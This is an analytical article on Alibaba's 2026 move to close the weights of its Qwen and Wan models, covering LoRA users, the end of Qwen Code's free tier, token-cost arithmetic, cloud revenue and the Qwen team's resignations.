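The greatest loss for many hobbyists and studios is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts an image or video model to a particular style, face or product. For example, one layer of the model might be a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Training a LoRA leaves W unchanged and produces two narrow tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses W + BA. Together A and B have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W, so the files are small enough to share easily and users can combine several of them.

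Training A and B requires W, because the software has to run examples through the full model and work backwards from the errors. Loading the finished file also requires W. A provider could do both on its own servers, but customers would then depend on it to offer the service and keep the same base model running. LoRAs are specific to the model they were trained on, so a collection made for Wan 2.2 is no use with Wan 2.7.

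Add-ons such as LoRAs appear quickly when a model's weights are open. Qwen was pointing users to a LoRA for portraits five days after it released Qwen-Image. Civitai lets users train LoRAs for several open models and apply ones made by other people. Its notes mention more than a thousand add-ons of a related type for one model, Anima. The entry announcing Wan 3.0 does not mention LoRAs.

Closed models offer a partial substitute for LoRAs. Wan2.7-Image accepts nine reference pictures, and Wan 3.0 can keep a character, prop or style consistent with reference material. That may be enough for someone who needs the same cartoon character in six scenes. An artist who has built a style from hundreds of drawings, or who sells add-ons to others, would lose more without LoRAs.

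Second, users lose local workflows. In ComfyUI, a user can link an image model to other steps, such as fixing a figure's pose or sharpening the result, and run the whole chain on one machine. Outsiders can also make an open model run faster or on less powerful hardware. A research institute at China Unicom, a telecoms company, developed a method that makes Qwen-Image run nearly three times as fast. Another tool fits the model into 4 gigabytes of graphics memory by loading it one layer at a time. The program described in *wan2gp studio* runs some video models with 6 gigabytes, supports LoRAs and can download files from Civitai.

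Still, running a model locally can require expensive hardware. Atlas Cloud points out that the official instructions for the largest Wan 2.2 model call for at least 80 gigabytes of graphics memory on a single chip, far more than a gaming card has. A smaller 5-billion-parameter version fits on a 24-gigabyte card, and compressed copies of the large model need less memory but lose some quality.

Users of a hosted model pay for every attempt, including the failures, while people who run a model on their own hardware pay only for electricity. Alibaba charges 1.2 yuan per second for Wan 3.0 at 1080p, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026), so a 30-second clip costs 36 yuan. If only one attempt in three is usable, each usable clip costs an average of 108 yuan.

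The company that hosts a model also controls its filters. It can reject prompts or block finished images, and it can change its rules at any time. People who have the weights can remove such limits, even those trained into the model. Civitai's page on Hugging Face, for example, includes a compressed copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B, altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Removing limits helps an artist whose horror scenes a filter keeps blocking, but it is equally useful to someone making sexual images of a real person without consent. Closing the weights gives Alibaba a way to stop people from using its models to make such sexual images, though it has not given this as its reason.

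Wan 2.2 remains free to download and use, but it makes silent video. Wan 2.7 can generate matching sound and clips of up to 15 seconds, and Wan 3.0 can make clips of up to 30 seconds. Users can also switch to another company's downloadable model. On 11 August 2026, Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2.5, a 22-billion-parameter model that generates video and sound together. Businesses with less than $10 million in annual revenue can use it for free.

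### Seedance, Kling and Happy Horse

By closing its main video models, Alibaba adopted the same approach as its closest Chinese competitors. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Kuaishou, which runs a rival short-video app, had released Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 by early February 2026. ChinaTalk described both models as proprietary and competitive with the best in the world. These competitors therefore put little commercial pressure on Alibaba to publish weights. Chinese labs were more divided on image models. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had released GLM-Image under the permissive MIT licence in January, and in April ComfyUI added an open-weight image model from Baidu.

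Alibaba's other video model, Happy Horse, caused more confusion. In April the Financial Times called it open, and the LLM Stats catalogue entry *Happy Horse 1.0* still lists its licence as Apache 2.0. The claim also appears in an online listing that describes a 15-billion-parameter model that can make a 1080p clip in about 38 seconds on one high-end Nvidia chip. CrePal, a company that blogs about AI video, objected that a licence named on a landing page means little without weights to download and code to run them.

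There is no sign that Alibaba has published those weights. It put Happy Horse on Model Studio on 27 April at $0.14 to $0.24 per second of video, according to Okmiku's *Alibaba HappyHorse-1.0*. Other companies also sold access. DataNorth's *Alibaba Launches HappyHorse-1.0* gives a price of $0.28 per second at 1080p on the hosting service fal, and OpenRouter's *HappyHorse 1.0* (2026) lists the model from just under $0.10 per second in June. The owner of a closed model can let several companies sell access to it, so these listings don't show that Happy Horse is open. The available evidence suggests that the Financial Times was wrong and that Happy Horse was a hosted-only model, like Wan 2.7.

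## The end of free access to Qwen Code

On 15 April 2026, five days before it released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Alibaba ended free use of its hosted models through Qwen Code, its coding agent. Paying users could still use the models. Ending free use was a separate decision from withholding weights, but Alibaba did both with Qwen3.6-Plus.

Many reports missed the difference. Sean complained in *Is Qwen Code Still Free?* that headlines such as "Free Qwen Is Dead" made it sound as if Alibaba had shut down the whole project. MiniMax, another Chinese lab, changed a model licence the same week, which may have added to the impression of a general retreat.

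### The program and the login

Qwen Code runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The user describes a task, and the program sends the task and the relevant files to a model, then carries out the edits and commands the model returns. The Qwen team adapted Qwen Code from Google's Gemini CLI and published the source code, so anyone can install it for free. But the program does not include a model, so it has to connect to one.

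Until April, the easiest way to connect was OAuth, a standard method for letting a program use someone's account without seeing the password. According to Qwen's *Authentication*, Qwen Code opened a login page in the browser the first time it ran, and the user signed in with a qwen.ai account. The program then saved a credential, which it renewed automatically and used for later requests. This credential replaced the secret key that API customers normally have to create and tie to a billing account, so users didn't need a payment card. They could make up to 60 requests a minute and 1,000 a day.

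The free model came from Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chat website, not its paid platform, Model Studio. Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ* explains this to users of OpenClaw, another open-source agent, who had tried to use the free model with a paid plan. The free login also worked outside Qwen Code. Ecosyste.ms' *opencode-qwen-auth* describes a plug-in that added it to a third agent, OpenCode.

### From 1,000 requests a day to none

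The free login started on 8 August 2025, according to ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026). That article is machine-written but cites the relevant change to the project's code. Alibaba was still improving the offer in early April 2026, when the Qwen team's weekly update announced that Qwen3.6-Plus was "free to use" in Qwen Code.

On 13 April the team cut the limit to 100 requests a day, and on 15 April it ended free access, according to Qwen's project page. *Qwen Code免费额度到期后变更策略*, a developer's post on the Chinese site Juejin, reproduces a notice dated 13 April that gave 15 April as the end date, so users had about two days' warning. Some accounts date the shutdown to 20 April, the day of the Max preview, but the project's announcements and the program's error message all give 15 April.

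In its GitHub notice, as quoted by Sean, the team called the change "a product strategy adjustment to better manage the free tier usage and costs". The cost explanation is plausible, given the figures below. "Product strategy" is vague and could include a wish to sell more subscriptions.

Qwen blocked new sign-ups but told existing users that they could use up their remaining quota. Qwen's updated *Authentication* warned that saved logins might keep working briefly before the server rejected them.

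### Where Alibaba sent users

The project page gave users four alternatives:

- Alibaba Cloud's Coding Plan, a monthly subscription
- OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models
- Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open models
- an API key of their own from any compatible provider

The Coding Plan had come in two tiers, Lite and Pro. The 17 March version of Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* lists Lite at $10, though Sean doubted that a $10 tier had ever been official. New customers could no longer buy Lite by the time the free login ended.

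| | Free login | Lite plan | Pro plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | Nothing | $10 | $50 |
| Requests per month | About 30,000 | 18,000 | 90,000 |
| Availability | Ended 15 April | No new customers from 20 March | Still on sale |

The free login thus allowed more requests than Lite, the plan Alibaba had been selling for $10. Lite had other advantages, including models from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, but someone who only wanted Qwen had little reason to buy it. Alibaba ended renewals of Lite on 13 April, the day it cut the free quota, according to Alibaba Cloud's Chinese site. The cheapest subscription left was Pro, at $50 a month.

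Alibaba Cloud's *Coding Plan overview* of 30 March restricts Pro to one person working interactively in a coding tool and forbids automated scripts. Subscribers could not get a refund. In China, where Pro costs 200 yuan a month, Alibaba still sells a limited number of subscriptions each day and releases them at 9:30 in the morning. That would explain why a Hacker News commenter kept finding the plan sold out in April.

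OpenRouter was much cheaper for people who could manage with an older model, because it offered Qwen3-Coder, an open model, for free. Sean reported a limit of about 50 requests a day, or 1,000 for anyone who had ever bought $10 of credit. Paying $10 therefore restored the old daily limit, though with a weaker model than Qwen3.6-Plus.

Some users stopped using Alibaba's models. The developer on Juejin first tried another open Qwen model through OpenRouter, found the free service restrictive, and then connected Qwen Code to LongCat, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan.

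### What a heavy user cost

A coding agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting. Each step of a task takes a separate request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation each time, including the files and test results so far.

If the first request contains 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds another 1,000, the model processes 10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1)/2 input tokens over n steps. A 20-step task uses 390,000 input tokens, an average of 19,500 per request. Doubling the number of steps to 40 roughly triples the total, to 1.18 million.

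At a rounded average of 20,000 input tokens per request, someone who used the full free quota sent Alibaba 20 million input tokens a day. According to a reseller, Alibaba Cloud's list price for Qwen3.6-Plus is $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Input that Alibaba has stored from an earlier request costs $0.05 per million tokens. In the 20-step example, 93% of the input repeats what the program has already sent, so storing it can save a lot. The table assumes 500 output tokens per request and shows the cost with none of the input stored and with 90% of it stored.

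| | Tokens per day | Nothing stored | 90% of input stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 20 million | $10.00 | $1.90 |
| Output | 0.5 million | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total per day | 20.5 million | $11.50 | $3.40 |
| Total for 30 days | 615 million | $345 | $102 |

A list price normally includes a profit, so these totals are upper bounds on what the user cost Alibaba unless it was selling the model at a loss. CinaGroup AI's lower price for Plus, about $0.28 per million tokens, may be the mainland China price. At that price, the input would cost $5.60 instead of $10.00.

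The free quota probably cost Alibaba well below list price to provide. A Pro subscriber who uses all 90,000 requests pays about $0.00056 per request, and at that rate the free quota was worth about $17 a month. Alibaba can charge so little partly because most subscribers won't use their full quota, so $17 is not a reliable estimate of its cost either.

Few people working by hand would have reached the old limit of 1,000 requests a day. Alibaba Cloud estimates that a simple task takes 5 to 10 requests and a complex one 10 to 30 or more. At 10 to 30 requests each, the old limit allowed 33 to 100 complex tasks a day. The limit of 100 requests allowed 3 to 10, few enough that a user could run out during an ordinary working day.

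A program running unattended could easily use the whole quota, and Qwen Code had just become better at working without supervision. The update that announced free use of Qwen3.6-Plus also introduced scheduled tasks, such as checking every 30 minutes whether a project's tests still passed. Users could also give the agent work from their phones through Telegram, WeChat or DingTalk.

It is not known how many users came near the limit. Ten thousand such users would have cost Alibaba at most $115,000 a day, or $34,000 with most of the input cached. A company of Alibaba's size could afford that, but the chips serving free users could have served paying customers instead.

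### Limits at Western companies

Western providers had the same problem with coding agents, and several restricted paying customers. About a week after Alibaba's shutdown, GitHub stopped accepting new individual subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot, and tightened limits for existing ones. It also reserved Claude Opus 4.7 for its $39-a-month plan. GitHub said that long agent sessions, often several at once, now used far more computing power than it had designed its plans for.

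Willison (2026) pointed out that Copilot had charged by the request, so a request that started a long chain of work reduced GitHub's margin. GitHub's new limits counted tokens instead. Alibaba's free login had a similar weakness, because a request with 200,000 tokens of context used no more of the quota than one with 2,000. The Coding Plan still counts requests.

The same day, Anthropic briefly changed its pricing page in a way that suggested Claude Code would require a $100-a-month plan, then reversed the change. In May it let subscribers use outside agents such as OpenClaw again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent.

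Google had also sharply cut free use of some Gemini models through its API. Someone replying on Google's behalf in a developer forum thread, *Do they really think we wouldn't notice a 92% free tier quota?*, said the company needed the computing power for newer models and that developers should not expect any free tier to last.

Given these cases, the end of Qwen's free login is weak evidence that Alibaba was turning against openness. Companies that had never published the weights of their main models were also rationing coding agents because of cost and limited capacity. Alibaba's services show signs of a capacity shortage too. The Coding Plan limits how many requests a subscriber can run at once, and Alibaba adjusts that limit according to how busy its servers are.

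### What Qwen Code offers now

Qwen Code itself is still free and still being developed. A later version can operate other programs on the user's desktop. Qwen's announcement of that feature contrasted it with Anthropic's equivalent, which works only with Anthropic's models. Qwen's *Release v0.23.2*, from September 2026, added settings for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6, so OpenAI customers can use Alibaba's agent without paying Alibaba.

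Users can also connect Qwen Code to an open model on their own computer, with no daily limit. Alibaba published a suitable one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, within days of ending the free login. Sean's example, Qwen3-Coder-Next, needs more powerful hardware. It has 80 billion parameters and takes up about 46 gigabytes of memory even when compressed.

Alibaba still gives away some hosted use, mostly as short trials. Qwen Cloud, one of its sites selling model access, offers new customers a free quota that typically lasts 30 to 90 days, but they must add a bank card or PayPal account to activate it. In the site's example, the quota is a million tokens, which an agent sending 20,000 tokens per request would use up in 50 requests. In June, Qoder, another of Alibaba's coding products, gave every user 200 free requests a day to the closed Qwen3.7-Max. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026) gives the end date as 22 June,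 three weeks after the offer began.

The Coding Plan included Qwen3.6-Plus by May, according to Qwen Cloud's *AI coding subscriptions*. Individual developers in mainland China can now choose the cheaper Token Plan, which costs between 39 and 312 yuan a month and works with Qwen Code. The Token Plan includes the closed Qwen4-Max. Each request uses credits based on the model and the number of tokens, so long agent sessions use more credits.

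Alibaba Cloud's *Overview* of the Token Plan advertises 60% off Qwen3.8-Max between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., which suggests Alibaba has spare computing power overnight. Under the plan's terms, Alibaba may use subscribers' prompts and the model's answers to improve its models. Subscribers who stop using the plan end that permission only for future data.

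## Why open models earned Alibaba little

Open Qwen models brought Alibaba a huge number of users but little direct revenue. In November 2025 an interviewer at the University of Hong Kong asked Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, how the company made money while being so generous. "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer," Tsai replied, according to the South China Morning Post.

Tsai's remark was about the models themselves, but Alibaba does charge for the computing that runs them. Tsai compared this to a hotel, where guests rent a room instead of building one and pay extra for services. But when a model is open, any other company with enough chips can run it and charge for the computing too.

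### How a cloud company earns from a model

Alibaba's most basic way to make money from AI is to rent out graphics processors. Customers pay for the processors and run whatever they like on them, so Alibaba collects the same rent whether they run Qwen, a competitor's model or their own. In April 2026 Alibaba still earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue this way, according to the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*.

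Under model-as-a-service, Alibaba runs the model on its own chips and bills customers by the token. This can earn more per chip than renting the hardware out, because Alibaba can combine requests from many customers to keep it busy. Suppose a machine rents for $30 an hour and can generate 100 million tokens in that time (these figures are invented). If Alibaba sells those tokens at $0.50 per million, it takes in $50. The risk is that too few customers send requests and the machine sits idle.

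Subscriptions, such as the Coding Plan, sell much the same thing for a fixed monthly fee.

Alibaba can also build a model into other products, such as Accio Work, an AI agent for merchants who trade across borders. Accio Work had more than 50,000 paying merchants soon after its launch, according to *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's transcript of Alibaba's August 2026 results call. 程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that Accio had 100,000 paying companies by November. The Qwen app can instead bring in money when someone uses it to order from Alibaba's shops.

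Publishing a model's weights hurts model-as-a-service and the subscriptions that sell the same tokens in bulk. It doesn't hurt chip rental and may help it, since people who download a large model need chips to run it. It also does little harm to a shopping assistant, because a competitor who copies the model still lacks Alibaba's shops and merchants.

### What open weights do to the price

Suppose the machine in the example costs $20 an hour to own and run, or $0.20 per million tokens. Alibaba charges $0.50. Another host downloads the weights, pays about the same for hardware and electricity, and charges $0.40. A third charges $0.30. Customers can switch easily because the model is identical, so the price keeps falling until it is close to $0.20, where hosts make no profit.

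The other hosts can accept a thin margin more easily than Alibaba because they didn't pay to train the model. If Alibaba keeps the weights closed, anyone who wants that model has to buy it from Alibaba or one of its resellers.

In practice the price stays above cost because hosts differ in speed and reliability, and businesses will pay for security and support. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund, told the South China Morning Post that most people don't want to install, update and debug open-source software themselves. That explains why they pay a host, but they have no particular reason to choose Alibaba.

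Zhang Jiang, a consultant to AI start-ups, told the same newspaper that competition from both Chinese and American models was pushing prices down. Closing a model protects Alibaba from companies that would host it, but not from rival open models that are about as good.

The newspaper contrasted the single-digit margins of Alibaba's cloud business with margins of about 40 to 50% at OpenAI and Anthropic, which control who can run their models. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because Alibaba's figure is an operating margin for a whole cloud division, while the figure for OpenAI and Anthropic looks like a gross margin, which leaves out research costs and most other overheads.

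### Open and closed release compared

The monthly profit from selling access to a model is roughly:

profit = tokens used × the developer's share of them × margin per token

The margin is the price minus the cost of running the model. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Tokens used per month | Developer's share | Margin per million tokens | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 trillion | 30% | $0.10 | $3 million |
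| Closed | 50 trillion | 100% | $0.30 | $15 million |

With the open model, the developer serves 30 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens used and makes a profit of ten cents per million, or $3 million. Closing the model halves total use to 50 trillion tokens, but the developer now serves all of them and makes 30 cents per million. Its profit rises fivefold, to $15 million.

These volumes are modest compared with the whole country's use, which a Chinese regulator in March 2026 put at 140 trillion tokens a day (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*).

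The formula leaves out the cost of training, which is the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. That cost still matters because the developer has to pay for the next model. If training cost $60 million, another invented figure, the closed model would earn it back in 4 months and the open one in 20. Few models stay at the top for 20 months. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max within three months of the previous version, according to its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026).

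### When open release pays better

The developer earns more by closing the model if the closed version keeps more than 10 trillion of the original 100 trillion tokens. This 10% break-even point is the developer's share under open release multiplied by the ratio of its open margin to its closed margin, or 0.30 × (0.10 ÷ 0.30).

Whether the closed model passes this test depends heavily on its margin. If good open models from other companies held that margin down to $0.12, the closed model would need to keep 25 trillion tokens. Many users of an open model chose it because it was free or because they could run it privately, and they would leave at once, so a closed model that is no better than the free ones could easily fail.

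The result also reverses if the open model brings in enough other business, which in the example means an extra $12 million of profit a month. Alibaba's cloud division had a profit margin of about 9% in the year to March 2026, judging by the figures in China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba's AI cloud hits US$5B run rate*. At that margin, the developer would need about $133 million of extra sales a month.

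Renting chips to the other hosts would probably not be enough. In the example, they serve 70 trillion tokens, so the developer would have to make $0.17 in rental profit per million tokens, more than it makes by serving the model itself. It would need to sell storage, databases and other services as well, or win customers who stay for years.

The programmer Joel Spolsky described this case for open release in 2002 as "commoditising your complement". Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink. If one becomes cheap, people buy more of the other. Google gave away Android, its phone software, and earned money from searches on the phones.

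An open model complements every cloud, though, not only Alibaba's. A company in California that downloads Qwen and runs it on an American cloud pays Alibaba nothing. Alibaba has a better chance of getting the business in China, where it had 38.1% of the AI cloud market in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia.

The South China Morning Post noted that cloud revenue had been Alibaba's biggest source of growth since 2024, a year after the company began publishing Qwen models. This timing is weak evidence that the models caused the growth, because demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Alibaba has not said how many of its cloud customers came because of Qwen.

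### Revenue before the April closures

Alibaba's cloud unit was growing quickly when the company began closing its models. In the December 2025 quarter, the unit's revenue rose 36% to 43.3 billion yuan. Its margin was 9%, according to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

The Financial Times reported in April that model-as-a-service made up only a small part of Alibaba's cloud revenue and that fierce competition kept its margins low. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the newspaper that the Qwen team had focused too much on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". This person was defending a change of leadership at Qwen, so they had a reason to make the old approach look bad.

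Alibaba had assumed that it would profit as the use of open models grew, according to an AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Alibaba Overhauls Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026). Model use did grow. In AllMind's March transcript, *Q3 2026 Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings Call*, chief executive Eddie Wu said that token use on Model Studio had increased sixfold in three months and that he expected model-as-a-service to become the cloud division's largest product.

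### ByteDance and the market for tokens

Alibaba also faced strong competition from ByteDance for customers who buy tokens. ByteDance had built its cloud sales strategy around token use, according to the Financial Times, while Alibaba still earned most of its AI revenue from renting chips.

Omdia estimated that Alibaba had 35.8% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, ahead of Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud service), Huawei and Tencent. But ByteDance's capital spending in 2025 was higher, at nearly 150 billion yuan compared with Alibaba's 123.8 billion, according to Caixin. Gordon pointed out that ByteDance is a private company, so it faces less pressure from shareholders to show a profit.

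ByteDance also had far more people using its chatbot, Doubao. During the Spring Festival holiday in February, Doubao had 145 million daily users and Alibaba's Qwen app had 40 million, according to Caixin. (Gordon gives 100 million for Doubao.) A popular chatbot is expensive to run, but it gives a company a large and steady volume of requests, which should help it learn to serve tokens cheaply.

ByteDance could offer Alibaba's open Qwen models to its own cloud customers, but it kept most of its own models closed, so Alibaba could not host Doubao's models without permission. By publishing its best models, Alibaba was giving its main competitor something to sell and getting nothing similar in return. Alibaba avoided this with one model, Qwen3.6-Plus, by keeping it closed.

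### The $100 billion target

In March 2026 Wu set a goal of more than $100 billion a year in cloud and AI revenue within five years. Caixin's digest says this requires growth of 45% a year. That seems too high if the starting point is the cloud division's revenue, which was about $6.3 billion in the December quarter, or $25.2 billion at an annual rate. From there, growth of about 32% a year would reach $100 billion in five years.

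This is because the target covers only external revenue, meaning sales to customers outside Alibaba. The cloud division also sells services to Alibaba's own businesses, such as its shopping sites. Wu uses the word "external" in AllMind's transcript, and Morningstar's *Alibaba Earnings* also describes the goal as an external revenue target.

Wu said on the same call that Alibaba Cloud's external revenue for the financial year that began in April 2025 had passed 100 billion yuan by the end of February. Those 11 months imply an annual rate of about 109 billion yuan, or $15.9 billion.

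| Base | Annual revenue | Growth needed to reach $100 billion in five years |
|---|---|---|
| All cloud revenue, December 2025 quarter | $25.2 billion | 32% |
| External cloud revenue, April 2025 to February 2026 | $15.9 billion | 44% |

Growth of exactly 45% a year implies a base of $15.6 billion. The small difference could easily come from rounding or the exchange rate, so Caixin's figure is almost certainly external revenue.

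Model-as-a-service would have to grow even faster to become the largest product. Its annual run rate was about $2.4 billion in August, and just a quarter of the $100 billion target would be more than ten times that.

### Results from May to November 2026

In May Alibaba reported its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of AI spending, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). Wu said the company was putting AI growth ahead of profit. The loss is weak evidence about open models, because Alibaba was also spending heavily on fast delivery of meals and groceries. According to MarketBeat, consumer businesses of that kind were the main reason adjusted earnings fell 57% in the previous quarter.

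When it reported the loss, Alibaba also forecast that annualised recurring revenue from its model and application services would pass 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in the June quarter and 30 billion yuan by the end of the year. Annualised recurring revenue, also called a run rate, is the current level of regular payments scaled up to a full year.

Growth then accelerated, and by August the run rate had passed 16 billion yuan, which would be about 8% of the cloud division's revenue. The share for model-as-a-service alone may be lower, because Wu used the figure for "model and application services" in prepared remarks. Later in the call, however, an executive used it for model-as-a-service alone.

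The table shows results for Alibaba's two AI divisions in billions of yuan. Profit here means adjusted EBITA, an operating measure that excludes share-based pay and some other costs.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Revenue from AI products | Cloud profit | Loss on AI labs and apps | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 33.4 | Not given | 2.4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| June 2026 | 48.4 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 13.9 | −8.2 |
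| September 2026 | 61.0 | 17.9 | 8.8 | 10.5 | −1.7 |

The June figures come from Alibaba, and the September figures come from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. The combined result is more useful for judging whether AI is profitable, because the labs division pays to train Qwen and run the Qwen app, and the cloud division's results exclude those costs. On this measure, Alibaba was still losing money on cloud and AI together in September 2026, though much less than in June.

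*阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) reported that cloud sales to outside customers rose 64% in the September quarter and that the cloud division's margin reached 14.5%. Annualized revenue from AI products was about $10.7 billion, above the nearly $10 billion management had expected in August.

These results are much better than those before April, but they don't show that closing the models caused the improvement. Token use on Model Studio had already increased sixfold before Alibaba closed Qwen3.6-Plus. Demand for agents was growing across the industry, and Alibaba and several other Chinese companies had begun to raise prices by April, Gordon noted. Alibaba also published the weights of its flagship in August, in the middle of the fastest growth.

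### Why the margins improved

In April the Financial Times described model-as-a-service as a low-margin business, but in May, according to Liu, Wu said that the high margins on model and application services were "becoming increasingly apparent". Alibaba has not published a figure for these margins.

On the August call, an analyst asked whether the spread of open models would hurt profits. An executive replied that Alibaba made about the same gross margin on other companies' models as on its own. Most of the revenue came from Qwen, but revenue from the other models was "also not small". The executive added that having many open models available was good for a cloud provider, because customers often want several models with different strengths.

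This doesn't fit the worked comparison very well. If closed models earned three times as much per token, Alibaba's own models, several of which were closed by then, should have had a clearly higher margin than the models it hosted for others.

A chip shortage is the most likely explanation. The argument that hosts will push the price down to cost holds only if they have spare machines to fill. In August, Alibaba said that demand for computing exceeded supply and that it expected the shortage to last until at least 2030. A host that can already sell every hour of chip time has no reason to undercut its competitors. The price it can charge depends more on how scarce chips are than on who owns the model.

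The same shortage could explain why Alibaba's leaders now spoke more favorably of open models. Wu said in August that a thriving open-source ecosystem increased demand for Alibaba's cloud, the opposite of what the insider had told the Financial Times in April. Both statements could have been right when they were made, because giving away a model costs Alibaba less when its chips are fully booked anyway. However, extra demand is also less useful to Alibaba when it can't meet it.

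The equal margins raise the question of why Alibaba should pay to train models at all if it earns as much by hosting someone else's. The executive answered that Alibaba wanted to build more intelligent models and eventually artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. Giving a personal opinion, an executive also called selling models by API a "short-term transitional approach" and expected the larger earnings to come later, from delivering finished work such as research and product development.

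Until then, growth uses up cash. The executive said that AI equipment pays for itself in about three years, so growth below 33% a year would produce positive cash flow. For example, equipment that cost 300 billion yuan would bring in 100 billion a year, enough to expand it by a third. Alibaba chose to grow faster than that, and in the September quarter it had a net cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan.

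In November Wu kept the $100 billion target, now set for 2030 with a 20% profit margin, but forecast cloud growth of only 30 to 45% for the coming year. When Wu announced the target, reaching it required average growth of about 45%, the top of that range. Wu attributed the forecast to new export controls on computing and to uncertain supplies, 饶 reported.

### The shortage of money in China

ChinaTalk argued in April that Chinese labs were closing their models because they had far less funding than American ones. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor who put $20 million into Alibaba in its early days, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic and about $100 million into the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu. ChinaTalk estimated that Western venture capital was six times the size of China's and was going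 entirely to American labs.

The Chinese government had spent hundreds of billions on chips but had only begun to support labs directly, and ChinaTalk doubted that it would ever pay for open models. Investors can cover an American lab's losses for years. On this argument, a Chinese lab has to fund its next model with earnings from its current one, which is harder if it gives the current one away.

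The argument is stronger for start-ups than for Alibaba, whose e-commerce business made an adjusted profit of 39.7 billion yuan in the June quarter. Alibaba also raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) by selling new shares in August and said it would spend all of it on AI. Still, according to Gordon, its capital spending in 2025 was about $17 billion, compared with $94 billion at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $75 billion at Meta. Alibaba had to choose its spending more carefully, and its senior managers had already questioned the cost of training open models.

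However, a lab that is short of money doesn't always close its models. If it has few chips, it can't serve a popular model to everyone who wants it, so it may lose little by letting others serve it. An open release can also bring publicity to a lab that can't afford much advertising.

### Open release as cheap marketing

ChinaTalk conceded part of this point. A lab can now train a reasonably good model for much less than the best ones cost, partly by distillation (training it on a stronger model's output). The lab can then attract attention more easily by giving the model away than by trying to sell it when nobody wants to pay for it.

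Publishing a finished model costs very little. The developer uploads the files, and other people write the guides, make compressed versions and adapt the model to new uses. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times and built more than 300,000 derivatives. A company would have to spend a great deal on advertising to become as well known among foreign developers.

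The main cost of releasing a model openly is lost sales, which are small for a model that runs on a laptop and much larger for a flagship. Daniel Yue, who studies open-source business at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told the South China Morning Post that most AI companies now mix open and closed releases because the model is only one part of what they sell.

Downloads are a poor measure of how well open models work as advertising, because a single developer or automated system can download the same file many times. A better measure would be how many people try an open Qwen model and later pay Alibaba for something. Alibaba has not published that number, so outsiders can't tell whether an open flagship brings in enough business to make up for the sales it loses.

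## The change of leadership at Qwen

Alibaba's managers were questioning the value of open models before the company released the closed Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April 2026. Four weeks before the release, the Qwen team had lost its technical lead, Lin Junyang (Junyang Lin in Western order), Alibaba's best-known advocate of releasing models openly. Chief executive Eddie Wu promised to keep the open-source strategy, but within two weeks he moved the team into a new division meant to earn more from AI.

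Lin's departure may not be why Alibaba closed its models. Alibaba had also closed models while he was there, and people inside the company gave reporters several other reasons for his departure.

### The resignations

Lin, who trained as a linguist, joined Alibaba in 2019 and took charge of the Qwen project in 2022. On 2 March 2026 his team released the last four small Qwen3.5 models, which Elon Musk praised on X. Lin handed in his resignation the next afternoon, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), an English account of reports by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. Just after midnight he posted, without giving a reason, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

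Yu Bowen, who ran post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools after it has learned from a huge body of text, left the same day. So did Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and credited Lin with pushing for a possible Qwen base in Singapore. "Now that he's gone, there's no reason left to stay," Kaixin Li wrote, as quoted in Finviz's *Elon Musk Praised Alibaba's LLM. Then Its Leader Quit* (2026). Several younger researchers reportedly resigned as well.

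Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, had left in January and gone to Meta, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026), although The Decoder also listed Hui among those who followed Lin out. Meta would have been an odd choice for someone leaving over open models, because it was also shifting its focus away from its open Llama family.

The team had been losing senior people for some time. Zhou Chang, a former technical head, left for ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete agreement.

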